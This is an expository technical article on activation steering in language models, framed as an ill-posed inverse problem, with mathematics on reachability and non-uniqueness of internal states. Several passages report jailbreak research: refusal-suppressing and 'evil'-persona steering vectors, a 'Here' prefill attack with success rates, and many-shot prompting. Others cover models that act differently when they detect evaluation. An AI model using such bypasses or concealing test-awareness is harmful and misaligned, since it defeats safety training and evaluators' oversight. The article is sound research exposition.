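# Non-uniqueness in steering language models from desired outputs to internal states

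## Steering a language model and the inverse problem it poses

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal state, the numbers it computes as it runs. The weights, which are the parameters set by training, stay the same. For example, to make the prose more formal, a user can add a vector to the internal state partway through the computation, and the remaining layers continue from the edited state. Usually the user chooses an edit and then observes the output. The user can instead choose the output and solve for an internal state that produces it. This is an inverse problem, because it works backwards through a known process from result to cause. Inverse problems often have no solution, more than one solution, or solutions that change greatly when the data change slightly. In steering, the usual difficulty is having more than one solution. This matters because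 two internal states that produce the same answer to one question may produce different answers to the next.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ask Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The model gives most of its probability to the right day, here Friday, and most of the remainder to the neighbouring days. The inverse problem is to find an internal state that would move the answer to Sunday without changing the question or the weights.

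### From a prompt to the next word

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer text, software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Almost all current language models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a chain of additions to a vector.

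The model first replaces each token of the prompt with a row of numbers from an embedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. In Gaperon, the Llama-style model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each row has 4,096 numbers, and the embedding is followed by 32 layers. Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions.

Each layer then adds to the vector twice. First, its attention block compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what they contain. This carries information about "four" and "Monday" to the end of the question. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result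 to the vector. A rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before each block. Because the blocks only add to the vector, each position keeps one running vector from the first layer to the last. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation, or internal state.

The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. An unembedding matrix turns this vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

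### Adding a vector

Steering intervenes in the residual stream between two layers. If h is the activation at the chosen layer, the steerer replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a list as long as h, and α is a single number that sets the strength. In the convention of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a positive α pushes the model towards a behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. The layers above receive h′ instead of h and process it as they would process any other vector. For a reply of many tokens the edit usually recurs at every step, as it does in *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering several values at once. Even so, it costs far less than further training of the weights.

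The commonest recipe for v is the difference of means:

v = (average h over examples that show the behaviour) − (average h over examples that do not)

An early version, Activation Addition, dates from 2023 and needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many examples, which gives more robust vectors according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026). Averaging helps because the two prompts in a pair differ in many incidental ways, and these differences tend to cancel over many pairs. The examples can be two responses to a shared prompt, or two separate sets of prompts, as in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). The method does not need a large number of examples. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) used only 50 pairs for each of five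 traits, including formality and truthfulness, and added the vectors at the middle layer.

For the weekday question, the steerer would collect prompts whose answer is Sunday (six days after Monday, four days after Wednesday, one day after Saturday) and average their activations at the last position. They would do the same for prompts whose answer is Friday, then subtract the Friday average from the Sunday average to get v. Adding v with α = 1 moves the average Friday activation exactly to the average Sunday activation. The activation for "four days after Monday" differs from the Friday average, and adding v preserves that difference, so the result is near the Sunday average but not at it. With α = 0.5, the result is about halfway between the two averages, in a region where Wurgaft and colleagues often found outputs unlike any that the unedited model gives.

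Adding the vector doesn't guarantee the desired output. The vector records how two groups of internal states differ, but as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, its effect depends on the state it is added to and on all the computation that follows. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, so increasing α doesn't necessarily strengthen the same effect. Hewitt also built two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Hewitt used gradient descent, a procedure of repeated small corrections, to find vectors with these properties, so they are evidence that such directions exist, but not that a typical difference of means behaves this way. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies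 that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, and not obviously more natural.

### Starting from the output

The other approach fixes the output first. Hold the prompt constant and pick a layer and a position, say the last position at layer 16. Everything the model does after that point is then a function of one activation: 4,096 numbers go in, and probabilities come out. This is the forward map, F. Computing F(h) is easy, since it only takes running the rest of the model. The inverse problem is to take a target output y and find an h for which

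F(h) = y.

For a single prompt, solving for the new activation is equivalent to solving for the vector to add, because the vector is the new activation minus the old one. A vector that has to work on many prompts is harder to find because it must satisfy a separate equation for each prompt.

The target y has to specify how much probability Sunday gets and how the rest is distributed. Wurgaft and colleagues describe outputs in this task by eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. A sensible y would be the eight probabilities that the unedited model gives for "What day is six days after Monday?", with most of the probability on Sunday and a little on Saturday and Monday. A target of 90% Sunday and 10% Wednesday would pose a different and perhaps stranger problem.

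No formula inverts a transformer, so people solve the equation by gradient descent. They start from some vector, run the model, measure how far the output is from the target, change the vector slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) did this in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, before the difference-of-means recipes existed. They used the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, and kept its weights frozen while adjusting a random starting vector to make a target sentence as probable as they could. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, but vectors added at the embedding layer or just before the unembedding did badly. For 63 of 64 sentences, eight random starts all led to vectors that recovered the sentence exactly, an early sign that the solution is not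 unique.

The method is still in use. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning on a synthetic task, optimises one added vector to make correct final answers likely across many examples, with a small penalty on the vector's length. Wurgaft and colleagues fixed a series of outputs, such as a gradual shift from Thursday to Sunday, and optimised an activation for each one. They call the resulting path through activation space the pullback.

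### When the problem is well posed

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions a problem must meet for its solution to be useful. A solution must exist, be unique, and vary continuously with the data. A problem is well posed if it meets all three conditions and ill posed otherwise. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (Wang, Valavanis and colleagues, 2025) explains that most inverse problems of practical interest are ill posed, including sharpening a shaky photograph and reconstructing the inside of a patient's body from a scan.

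For a steerer the conditions translate as follows:

- If existence fails, no activation at the chosen layer gives the distribution that the steerer asked for, and the best on offer is something near it.
- Failure of uniqueness means that several activations give exactly the Sunday distribution, and the target contains nothing to choose between them.
- Without stability, a tiny change in the target, from 90% Sunday to 91%, can send the solution to a distant part of activation space.

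Stability matters in steering even though the person steering sets the target by hand and does not have a scanner's noisy measurements. The optimiser stops when the match is good enough rather than exact, which can have the same effect as noise. Slightly rewording the question can too, because it changes F.

Existence and uniqueness concern the whole of activation space. The region near one solution is easier to examine, using the Jacobian of F, a table of sensitivities. It has one row for each output probability and one column for each number in the activation h, and each cell holds the rate at which that probability changes as that number changes. Multiplying the table by a small change in h gives approximately the change in the output. For some changes in h, the effects of the individual numbers cancel out for every output probability. These changes make up the null space. Adding one of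 them to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath use this fact to argue that outputs alone cannot single out one steering vector as the right one.

In the weekday case, the table has eight rows and 4,096 columns, so the activation can move in far more independent directions than the output can. A target that fixes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, not just the eight weekday numbers, imposes far more conditions, so the solutions have to be counted again. The sensitivities also vary across activation space, so a long enough step along a null direction can change the output.

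When many solutions fit the data, a method needs some further rule for choosing among them. *Regularization of Inverse Problems by Neural Networks* (Haltmeier and Nguyen, 2020) observes that every workable method contains such a rule, sometimes without its designer noticing, since even stopping an optimiser early favours some solutions over others. In medical imaging, the rule can favour reconstructions that resemble the patient's actual body. Steering has no equivalent target, because no activation produced the answer "Sunday" to "four days after Monday"; the model never gave that answer. One can still ask which state the model would have reached if its own computation had led it to Sunday, but the equation F(h) = y does not contain that criterion, so someone has to add it.

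### Why the output does not settle it

Several different states could make the model answer Sunday. At a fairly early layer, the edited activation might resemble the one for "six days after Monday", as though the count had changed, or the one for "four days after Wednesday", as though the starting day had changed. Or it might leave the arithmetic unchanged and raise the score of the word "Sunday" in later layers. The one-word answer can't distinguish these states, though a follow-up question about how many days the model counted perhaps could.

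Even without steering, a model's activations contain much information that its answers do not reveal. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blue sphere was present. Simple classifiers could recover nearly everything about the scene from the residual stream with close to perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that no question had mentioned. The two logits for "yes" and "no" carried much less information, mainly about whether noise had corrupted the image, and the classifiers recovered more as they received more logits. So a target that specifies many probabilities constrains the internal state more tightly than one that specifies a single word. These results show that the information is present, but they do not establish that the model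 uses it.

This matters little for the weekday question but a good deal in safety work, because people judge models largely by their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and concluded that most of them appear to hide it rather than remove it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into text during an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

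Steering is one proposed remedy for that last problem. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave one way in tests and another way in real use, then used a steering vector to make it act during a test as if it were deployed. The test results would look the same whether the vector removed the model's recognition of the test or only blocked that recognition's usual effect on the output, but the difference matters to an evaluator. If the recognition is gone, the observed behaviour is probably what users would get. If it is still there, the vector may not have changed other behaviour that depends on it.

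## Whether the target output can be reached

Hadamard's first condition is existence. In steering, whether a solution exists depends on what counts as one, so it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does any vector at all make the model give the target output?
- Does any vector close to the activations of the unedited model do so?
- Does any prompt do so, with no editing?

An output that a prompt can produce may not be reachable by editing the model's internal state. For example, the prompt "What day is six days after Monday?" gives the Sunday distribution, but an edit may not be able to produce that distribution while the rest of the question about four days after Monday stays in place.

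### Limits at the output layer

The model's logits are Wh, where h is the final activation and W is the unembedding matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the possible logit vectors form only a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a roughly 128,000-dimensional space. Softmax gives log-probabilities equal to the logits minus one number shared by all tokens. A target distribution can therefore be reached only if adding some constant to all its log-probabilities gives a vector in that subspace. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gave this limit its name.

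A toy model with three tokens and a single number as its activation shows the effect. Let the logits for Saturday, Sunday and Monday be h, 0 and −h. Then for every h,

p(Saturday) × p(Monday) = p(Sunday)²

The model can give the three tokens probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but not 10%, 80% and 10%. Sunday can never be the most likely token. With two numbers per activation, the three tokens can sit at the corners of a triangle, and each can be the most likely. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves more generally that, at any width of two or more, suitable output weights let a model give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary.

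The original theorem concerns a model's fit to a whole language. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states it in terms of a matrix A of true log-probabilities, with one row for each context and one column for each token. If the model's width d is less than rank(A) − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows, the model gets at least one context wrong, whatever its weights. Steering is a different problem because the weights are frozen and there is often only one target.

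Few targets that fix the probability of every token in the vocabulary can be reached exactly. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) counts the orders in which a model can rank its tokens. For a random matrix with seven tokens and width three, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders are feasible, and the share shrinks very fast as models grow. The paper also tests one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against the instruction-trained version of the same model. Some activation in the second model reproduces the order of the first 2,480 tokens, but none reproduces the order of the first 2,481. Anyone steering a model toward a full distribution copied from a sibling model should therefore expect an approximate match at best.

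The limit is much looser for the most likely tokens, which are usually the ones that matter in steering. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of top tokens. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that a model can spread probability evenly over any chosen k tokens if and only if its width is at least 2k, which is 14 for the seven weekdays. This threshold assumes well-chosen output weights. Random weights need a width larger by a factor of order log(vocabulary size / k), and the match is then close but not exact.

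The bottleneck does prevent an edit from changing one token's logit by itself, so an edit that raises the logit for "Sunday" will shift many others as well. Godey and Artzi computed, on ordinary web text, the change in logits that most directly favours the actual next token. In models from five families, including Llama 3, between 95% and 99% of that change (measured by its norm) pointed in directions that no change in the final activation can produce.

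The final layer normalisation narrows the reachable set a little further. It rescales the final activation to a fixed length, so the possible activations form a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, checked this on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, and found that each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other. The ellipse limits how confident a model can be. The Sunday target can still be reached, because the unedited model already produces that distribution from its final activation on another prompt.

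### Reaching the target from an earlier layer

An edit at layer 16 has to lead to that final activation while the earlier positions still hold the original question. The relevant property is surjectivity, which means that every point in a function's output space has at least one input that leads to it. A chain of surjective functions is also surjective, and *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this fact to check a network block by block. Some blocks are not surjective for particular weights. For instance, an attention block with a zero value matrix outputs only zeros.

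For an edit at the last position, a short argument settles the matter. Each later block normalises its input before using it, so the amount it adds to the residual stream stays below a fixed bound, however large the stream is. The final activation is therefore

G(h) = h + b(h)

where b is continuous and bounded. To reach a chosen final activation z, the steerer needs an h with h = z − b(h). The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution. So any next-token distribution that is reachable at the output layer is also reachable from layer 16.

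This also shows that the existence of a solution means little when any vector is allowed. Multiplying a final activation that gives "Sunday" by a million and inserting it at layer 16 makes the model answer "Sunday" to any question, because the blocks in the remaining half of the model add almost nothing by comparison and the final normalisation removes the extra length. Requiring the vector to lie near natural activations excludes this solution, and for some targets it may exclude every solution. No comparable theorem covers this restricted problem, and whether a solution exists depends on how one measures nearness, for example by distance to a surface fitted to natural activations.

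The amount of information a vector can store limits the length of the targets it can produce. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so one vector can't select freely among texts longer than about 3,900 tokens. A one-word answer is far below this limit. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use this kind of count to prove that the length of text a user can force grows at most in proportion to the number of vectors the user controls, and that past that length the reachable share of texts shrinks exponentially. They tested this by optimising one to five soft prompt vectors, which are freely chosen vectors used in place of word embeddings, against a frozen model. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, exact reproduction of book passages succeeded up to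 a certain length and then failed abruptly, and that length rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of vectors. Across models, the theoretical limit on tokens per vector was roughly 5 to 20 times the observed rate, depending on the model and on how tightly they drew the bound.

### Different prompts give different activations

A prompt offers much less freedom than a vector, because each position must hold one of a fixed list of tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-position activations is injective, which means that no two different prompts give the same activation there. The result holds with probability one over the random initial weights, even though some parts of a transformer discard information, such as normalisation, which discards a vector's length.

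The proof fixes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights θ as the variable. Writing r for the activation at the last position, it considers

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Every operation in the model (multiplication, exponentials, softmax, normalisation and the usual nonlinear functions) is real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it near each point, so g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, in the way that x² − y² is zero only along two lines in the plane. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to show that almost all settings do.

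Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. They switch off all the layers if the two prompts differ in length or in their last token. The activation is then just the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose these so that the sum differs between the prompts. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token there.

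Random initial weights have probability zero of falling in a set with no volume. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs of prompts at once. The probability of a collision stays zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent is an analytic map that is locally invertible outside another set of no volume, so it can't shrink a region of weights to zero volume.

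The exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The theorem also doesn't cover models with rounded weights or non-smooth functions, though all 18 modern models surveyed by Nikolaou and colleagues use analytic functions in their feed-forward blocks.

Distinct activations could still be too close to tell apart, so they measured the distances between them. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, they found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. The closest pairs they inspected by hand were mostly snippets of code that differed only in the line breaks at the end.

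They then turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces it. It keeps that token, moves to the second position and repeats. Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and using gradients to choose which tokens to try first makes it much faster. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt. SipIt needs the activations at every position. The last activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but no efficient method exists for recovering the prompt from it.

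Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, approached the same problem by searching over continuous vectors and choosing a token only at the end of each search. Their best configuration recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2, while SipIt recovered 100% in their comparison and ran at least 27 times faster. Some searches settled in flat regions away from the correct token, which suggests that quite different input vectors can produce nearly the same activation. The injectivity theorem covers only token inputs, so it doesn't rule this out for arbitrary vectors.

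It also does not extend to the step from activation to output. Two final activations that point in the same direction but differ in length give practically the same probabilities, because the last normalisation removes the difference. Different activations share a top token even more often. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was "dog" each time, yet no two last-layer activations in Llama 3.1 8B were closer than 6.2. Finding how many states share an output requires a separate calculation.

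### Steered activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the activation that steering creates. This is consistent with the surjectivity argument above, which allows any vector as input rather than only prompts.

Intuitively, prompts are countable because they are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they could all be written in a list. The activations they produce are therefore also countable, and a countable set of points takes up no volume in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call everything between those points a hole. Shifting one of the points by a vector chosen without regard to the others will move it into a hole.

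Real steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so this intuition isn't yet a proof. The paper has three theorems, all for steering that adds a vector at every position:

- Theorem 4.2 covers a random vector. The probability that the steered activation equals the natural activation of any prompt, at any position, is zero.
- Theorem 4.4 gives the same conclusion for a difference-of-means vector computed from at least two prompts in each group.
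- Theorem 4.5 covers a vector built to force a match at one position. At the next position, the steered and natural activations almost surely differ.

Theorem 4.4 requires two prompts per group because, with only one, steering can reproduce another prompt's activation exactly. For example, subtracting the activation for "four days after Monday" from the activation for "six days after Monday" and adding the difference to the "four days" activation gives exactly the "six days" activation. However, Theorem 4.5 shows that the two runs separate again at the next token.

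All three proofs adapt the argument of Nikolaou and colleagues. The function g now measures the gap between a steered and a natural activation. For a difference-of-means vector, g is still real-analytic because the vector is a sum of analytic functions of the weights. The proof then needs one setting of the weights where the gap is not zero. For Theorem 4.4, Mishra and colleagues find one by assuming that prompt lengths vary between the groups and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a group. They call these assumptions realistic for practical data, but the weekday questions violate both, since they have equal lengths and all begin with "What". Chat prompts that share a template violate the second. The assumptions are used only to construct this setting of the weights, so the conclusion probably still holds in these cases, but the proof as written doesn't cover them.

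### Exact misses and distances

A proof that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation does not show that no prompt comes close. A random real number is almost surely irrational, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adding a random vector of length one billionth would almost surely produce an activation that no prompt gives, but it would not noticeably change the model's behavior. Rounding can also prevent exact matches. Mishra and colleagues report that processing prompts in batches introduces enough numerical variation that even unedited activations fail to match exactly, so their experiments accept a match when one token is far closer than the rest.

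The distance between steered and natural activations matters here, but the theorems don't give it. The experiments measure it in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gemma-3-1b, using ten test prompts for each of two steering vectors. One vector suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and the other induces an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations, where the distance to the correct token was close to zero. It failed at the first token in every case with steered activations, where even the nearest token was far from a match. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and running that prompt produced the unsteered reply. A 4-bit version of the Llama model, which the theorems don't cover, behaved similarly.

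These results show that the edit is large compared with numerical noise, but they are weaker evidence about whether another prompt comes close. Failure at the first position is almost guaranteed because the first activation depends on only one token, so it has just one natural value for each token in the vocabulary. At later positions, SipIt tests only continuations of the tokens it has already chosen, which here are mostly those of the original prompt. The search could therefore miss a longer or quite different prompt that comes closer.

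A second experiment tests many-shot prompting, which puts examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the real question. With enough examples, a model tends to comply. Mishra and colleagues used between 1 and 64 examples, with answers taken from the steered model, and measured the distance to the steered activations at matching positions. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples did get past refusals. In the other models, the distance increased only slightly. They conclude that many-shot prompting and steering work by different internal means. They may be right, but total distance also includes the many changes unrelated to refusal that dozens of added examples cause. Comparing the activations only along the refusal direction would be a fairer test. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of approximate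 closeness to future work.

For someone worried about misuse, though, matching the state is not necessary. Meyer and colleagues divide the space of final activations into regions according to the most likely next token. Any activation inside a region gives that token, so a prompt only has to land in the same region as the steered activation, and a region has volume where a point has none. Mishra and colleagues supply an example themselves: told to copy a steered reply, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced it word for word while its activations at those positions remained different. (Copying reveals nothing new, since the reply was already in the prompt.)

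Their "Here" attack is a more serious case. It makes the model begin its reply with the word "Here", which leads it to continue as though it had agreed to help. On 572 harmful requests, they counted a success whenever the reply contained no standard refusal phrase:

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
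| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the first two models, the single word "Here" does nearly as well as the steering vector, even though no prompt produces the steered activations. So the lack of a prompt that produces a state isn't evidence that users can't elicit the behaviour. In the third model, which had extra training against perturbations of its activations, steering succeeds but "Here" fails. This supports the paper's advice to test steering and prompting separately, because success with one doesn't establish success with the other. However, the third model's result covers only one prompting attack, and a better prompt might work.

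## How many internal states share one output

A weekday target has eight probabilities, while the activation to solve for has 4,096 numbers, so a reachable target usually has infinitely many solutions. The preimage of an output is the set of all activations that the forward map F sends to it. The dimension of the preimage measures how much freedom the target leaves in choosing an activation, and can be computed from the Jacobian of F.

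### The dimension count

Let d be the number of entries in the activation and r the rank of the Jacobian, which is the number of independent ways the output can respond to small changes in h. The null space has dimension d − r by the rank–nullity theorem. If the rank is the same at every activation near a solution, the constant rank theorem implies that the nearby solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, and the null space is tangent to it.

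The function F(h) = h₁² + h₂² shows why the dimension count requires the Jacobian to have constant rank. For the target 1, the solutions form a circle, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. For the target 0, the only solution is the origin, which has dimension 0, but the Jacobian is zero there, so its null space has dimension 2. The count fails because the rank is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else.

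The circle also shows that moving along a null direction keeps the output nearly constant only for small steps. At the point (1, 0), the null direction is vertical. A step of 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.01, but a step of 1 changes it to 2. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same applies to language models. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) works through a small sigmoid network in which the inputs that share an output lie on curves rather than straight lines. To move far along a preimage, the steerer therefore has to recompute the Jacobian every few steps.

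The count is also local, so it doesn't show whether the solutions form one connected set or several. If F(h) = h² for a single number h, the target 1 has two solutions, 1 and −1, and the null space at each has dimension zero. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) describes the general case, in which the inputs that share an output form a smooth surface that can have several disconnected pieces, with no path of same-output inputs between them. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) applies this theory to transformers. The states that produce Sunday through a changed count and those that produce it through a changed starting day could lie on one connected surface or on two separate ones, and the dimension would be the same either way.

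### A model with three numbers

Suppose an activation has three numbers and a matrix W turns it into logits for two tokens, A and B:

z = Wh, with W = [[2, 0, 0], [0, 0.1, 0]]

The logits are therefore 2h₁ and 0.1h₂. The target z = (1, 0.1) requires h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1, while h₃ can take any value. The rank is 2, so the preimage has dimension 3 − 2 = 1 and is a line.

Most steerers care about probabilities rather than logits, and softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. Here the difference is 0.9, which gives token A a probability of 71%. The activation (0.45, 0, 0) gives the same probabilities from different logits. Specifying less of the output makes the preimage larger:

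| What the steerer fixes | Condition on h | Dimension of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Both logits | h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1 | 1 |
| Both probabilities | 2h₁ − 0.1h₂ = 0.9 | 2 |
| Only that A is more likely than B | 2h₁ > 0.1h₂ | 3 |

h₃ can take any value without changing the logits, so it is an exact null direction. h₂ is a near-null direction because changing it by 1 moves a logit by only 0.1, whereas changing h₁ by 1 moves a logit by 2. If the steerer tolerates an error of 0.1 in each logit, h₁ must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, but h₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 2. The factors 2 and 0.1 are singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so 0.1 and 2 count equally toward it.

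### Seven conditions on 4,096 numbers

The eight probabilities of the weekday target sum to one, so fixing seven of them fixes the eighth. The Jacobian therefore has rank 7 at most. Where the rank is constant, the activations that give exactly the Sunday distribution form a surface of at least 4,096 − 7 = 4,089 dimensions. If the steerer asks only that "Sunday" be the most likely token, there is no equation to satisfy, and the solutions fill a region with all 4,096 dimensions.

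This is consistent with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different activations, because prompts produce almost none of the activations on the surface.

Editing several layers at once adds more unknowns. For example, adding a separate vector at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would give 131,072 unknowns and still only seven conditions. The same imbalance arises in *Trust Your Targets* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2026), which describes a method for training neural networks by first choosing better activations at every layer and then adjusting the weights to produce them. The unknowns far outnumber the outputs to correct, so infinitely many sets of activation changes would correct them, and the method selects one by limiting the size of the change.

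### Fixing every token's probability

When the target fixes the probability of every token, however, there are far more equations than unknowns. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, for example, so its unembedding matrix has about 31 times as many rows as columns.

At the last layer, the equations are easy to solve. Let g be the final activation after normalisation and wᵢ the row of the unembedding matrix for token i. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities removes the constant that softmax ignores:

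log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · g

With token j as a fixed reference, each other token gives one linear equation in g. Any 4,096 independent equations determine g. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to compress a model's output. For a model of this width, 4,097 probabilities are enough. There are fewer than 4,096 independent equations if some change in g raises every logit equally or leaves them all unchanged.

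Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the rank of the unembedding matrix in real models. They collected logits for more random prompts than the model had hidden dimensions, put them in a matrix and counted the singular values before a sharp drop. This count can't exceed the unembedding matrix's rank, so if it equals the number of hidden dimensions, the unembedding matrix has full rank. The two were equal for the first LLaMA 7B (4,096) and LLaMA 65B (8,192), and differed by at most one for three other models.

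The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to use only 757. At higher numerical precision, all 768 were in use, but about a dozen had very small singular values. As a result, g is unique in exact arithmetic but not at the model's normal precision.

These measurements used logits, so they don't test for a change that raises all logits equally. Nazir and colleagues provide indirect evidence about such a change, since their method uses only log-ratios. They trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the compressed output of a single step. It recovered 24.3% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method that used the full distribution. The compression therefore doesn't seem to have lost information that mattered for this task. They also found that some sets of tokens have almost dependent rows, so they selected tokens at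 random and used 100 more than necessary.

### What normalisation discards

Knowing g is not quite the same as knowing the activation x before normalisation. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides x by the root of its mean square. Leaving out a learned rescaling of each coordinate, which is reversible if no factor is zero, the formula is

g = x / √(ε + mean of x²)

If ε were zero, x and 2x would give the same g, and the preimage would be a ray from the origin. In practice ε is a small positive number, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Finlayson and colleagues point out that this keeps the length of g slightly below its maximum, by an amount that depends on the length of x. In exact arithmetic, g therefore determines x.

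The difference is tiny, though. If the mean square of x is 1, g reaches 99.9995% of its maximum length. Doubling x raises that to 99.9999%, which changes the logits by about four parts in a million. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can't represent such a small difference, so in practice the length of x can vary without changing the logits.

GPT-2 and some other models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry of x has no effect, whatever the value of ε. These models have one exact null direction in addition to the length.

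The count at layer 16 is the same. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes the Jacobian of one layer as the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the layer adds, which gives a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for Llama. Multiplying the matrices for the remaining layers gives the Jacobian from layer 16 to the final activation. This product is square, so its null space contains only the zero vector unless its determinant is zero.

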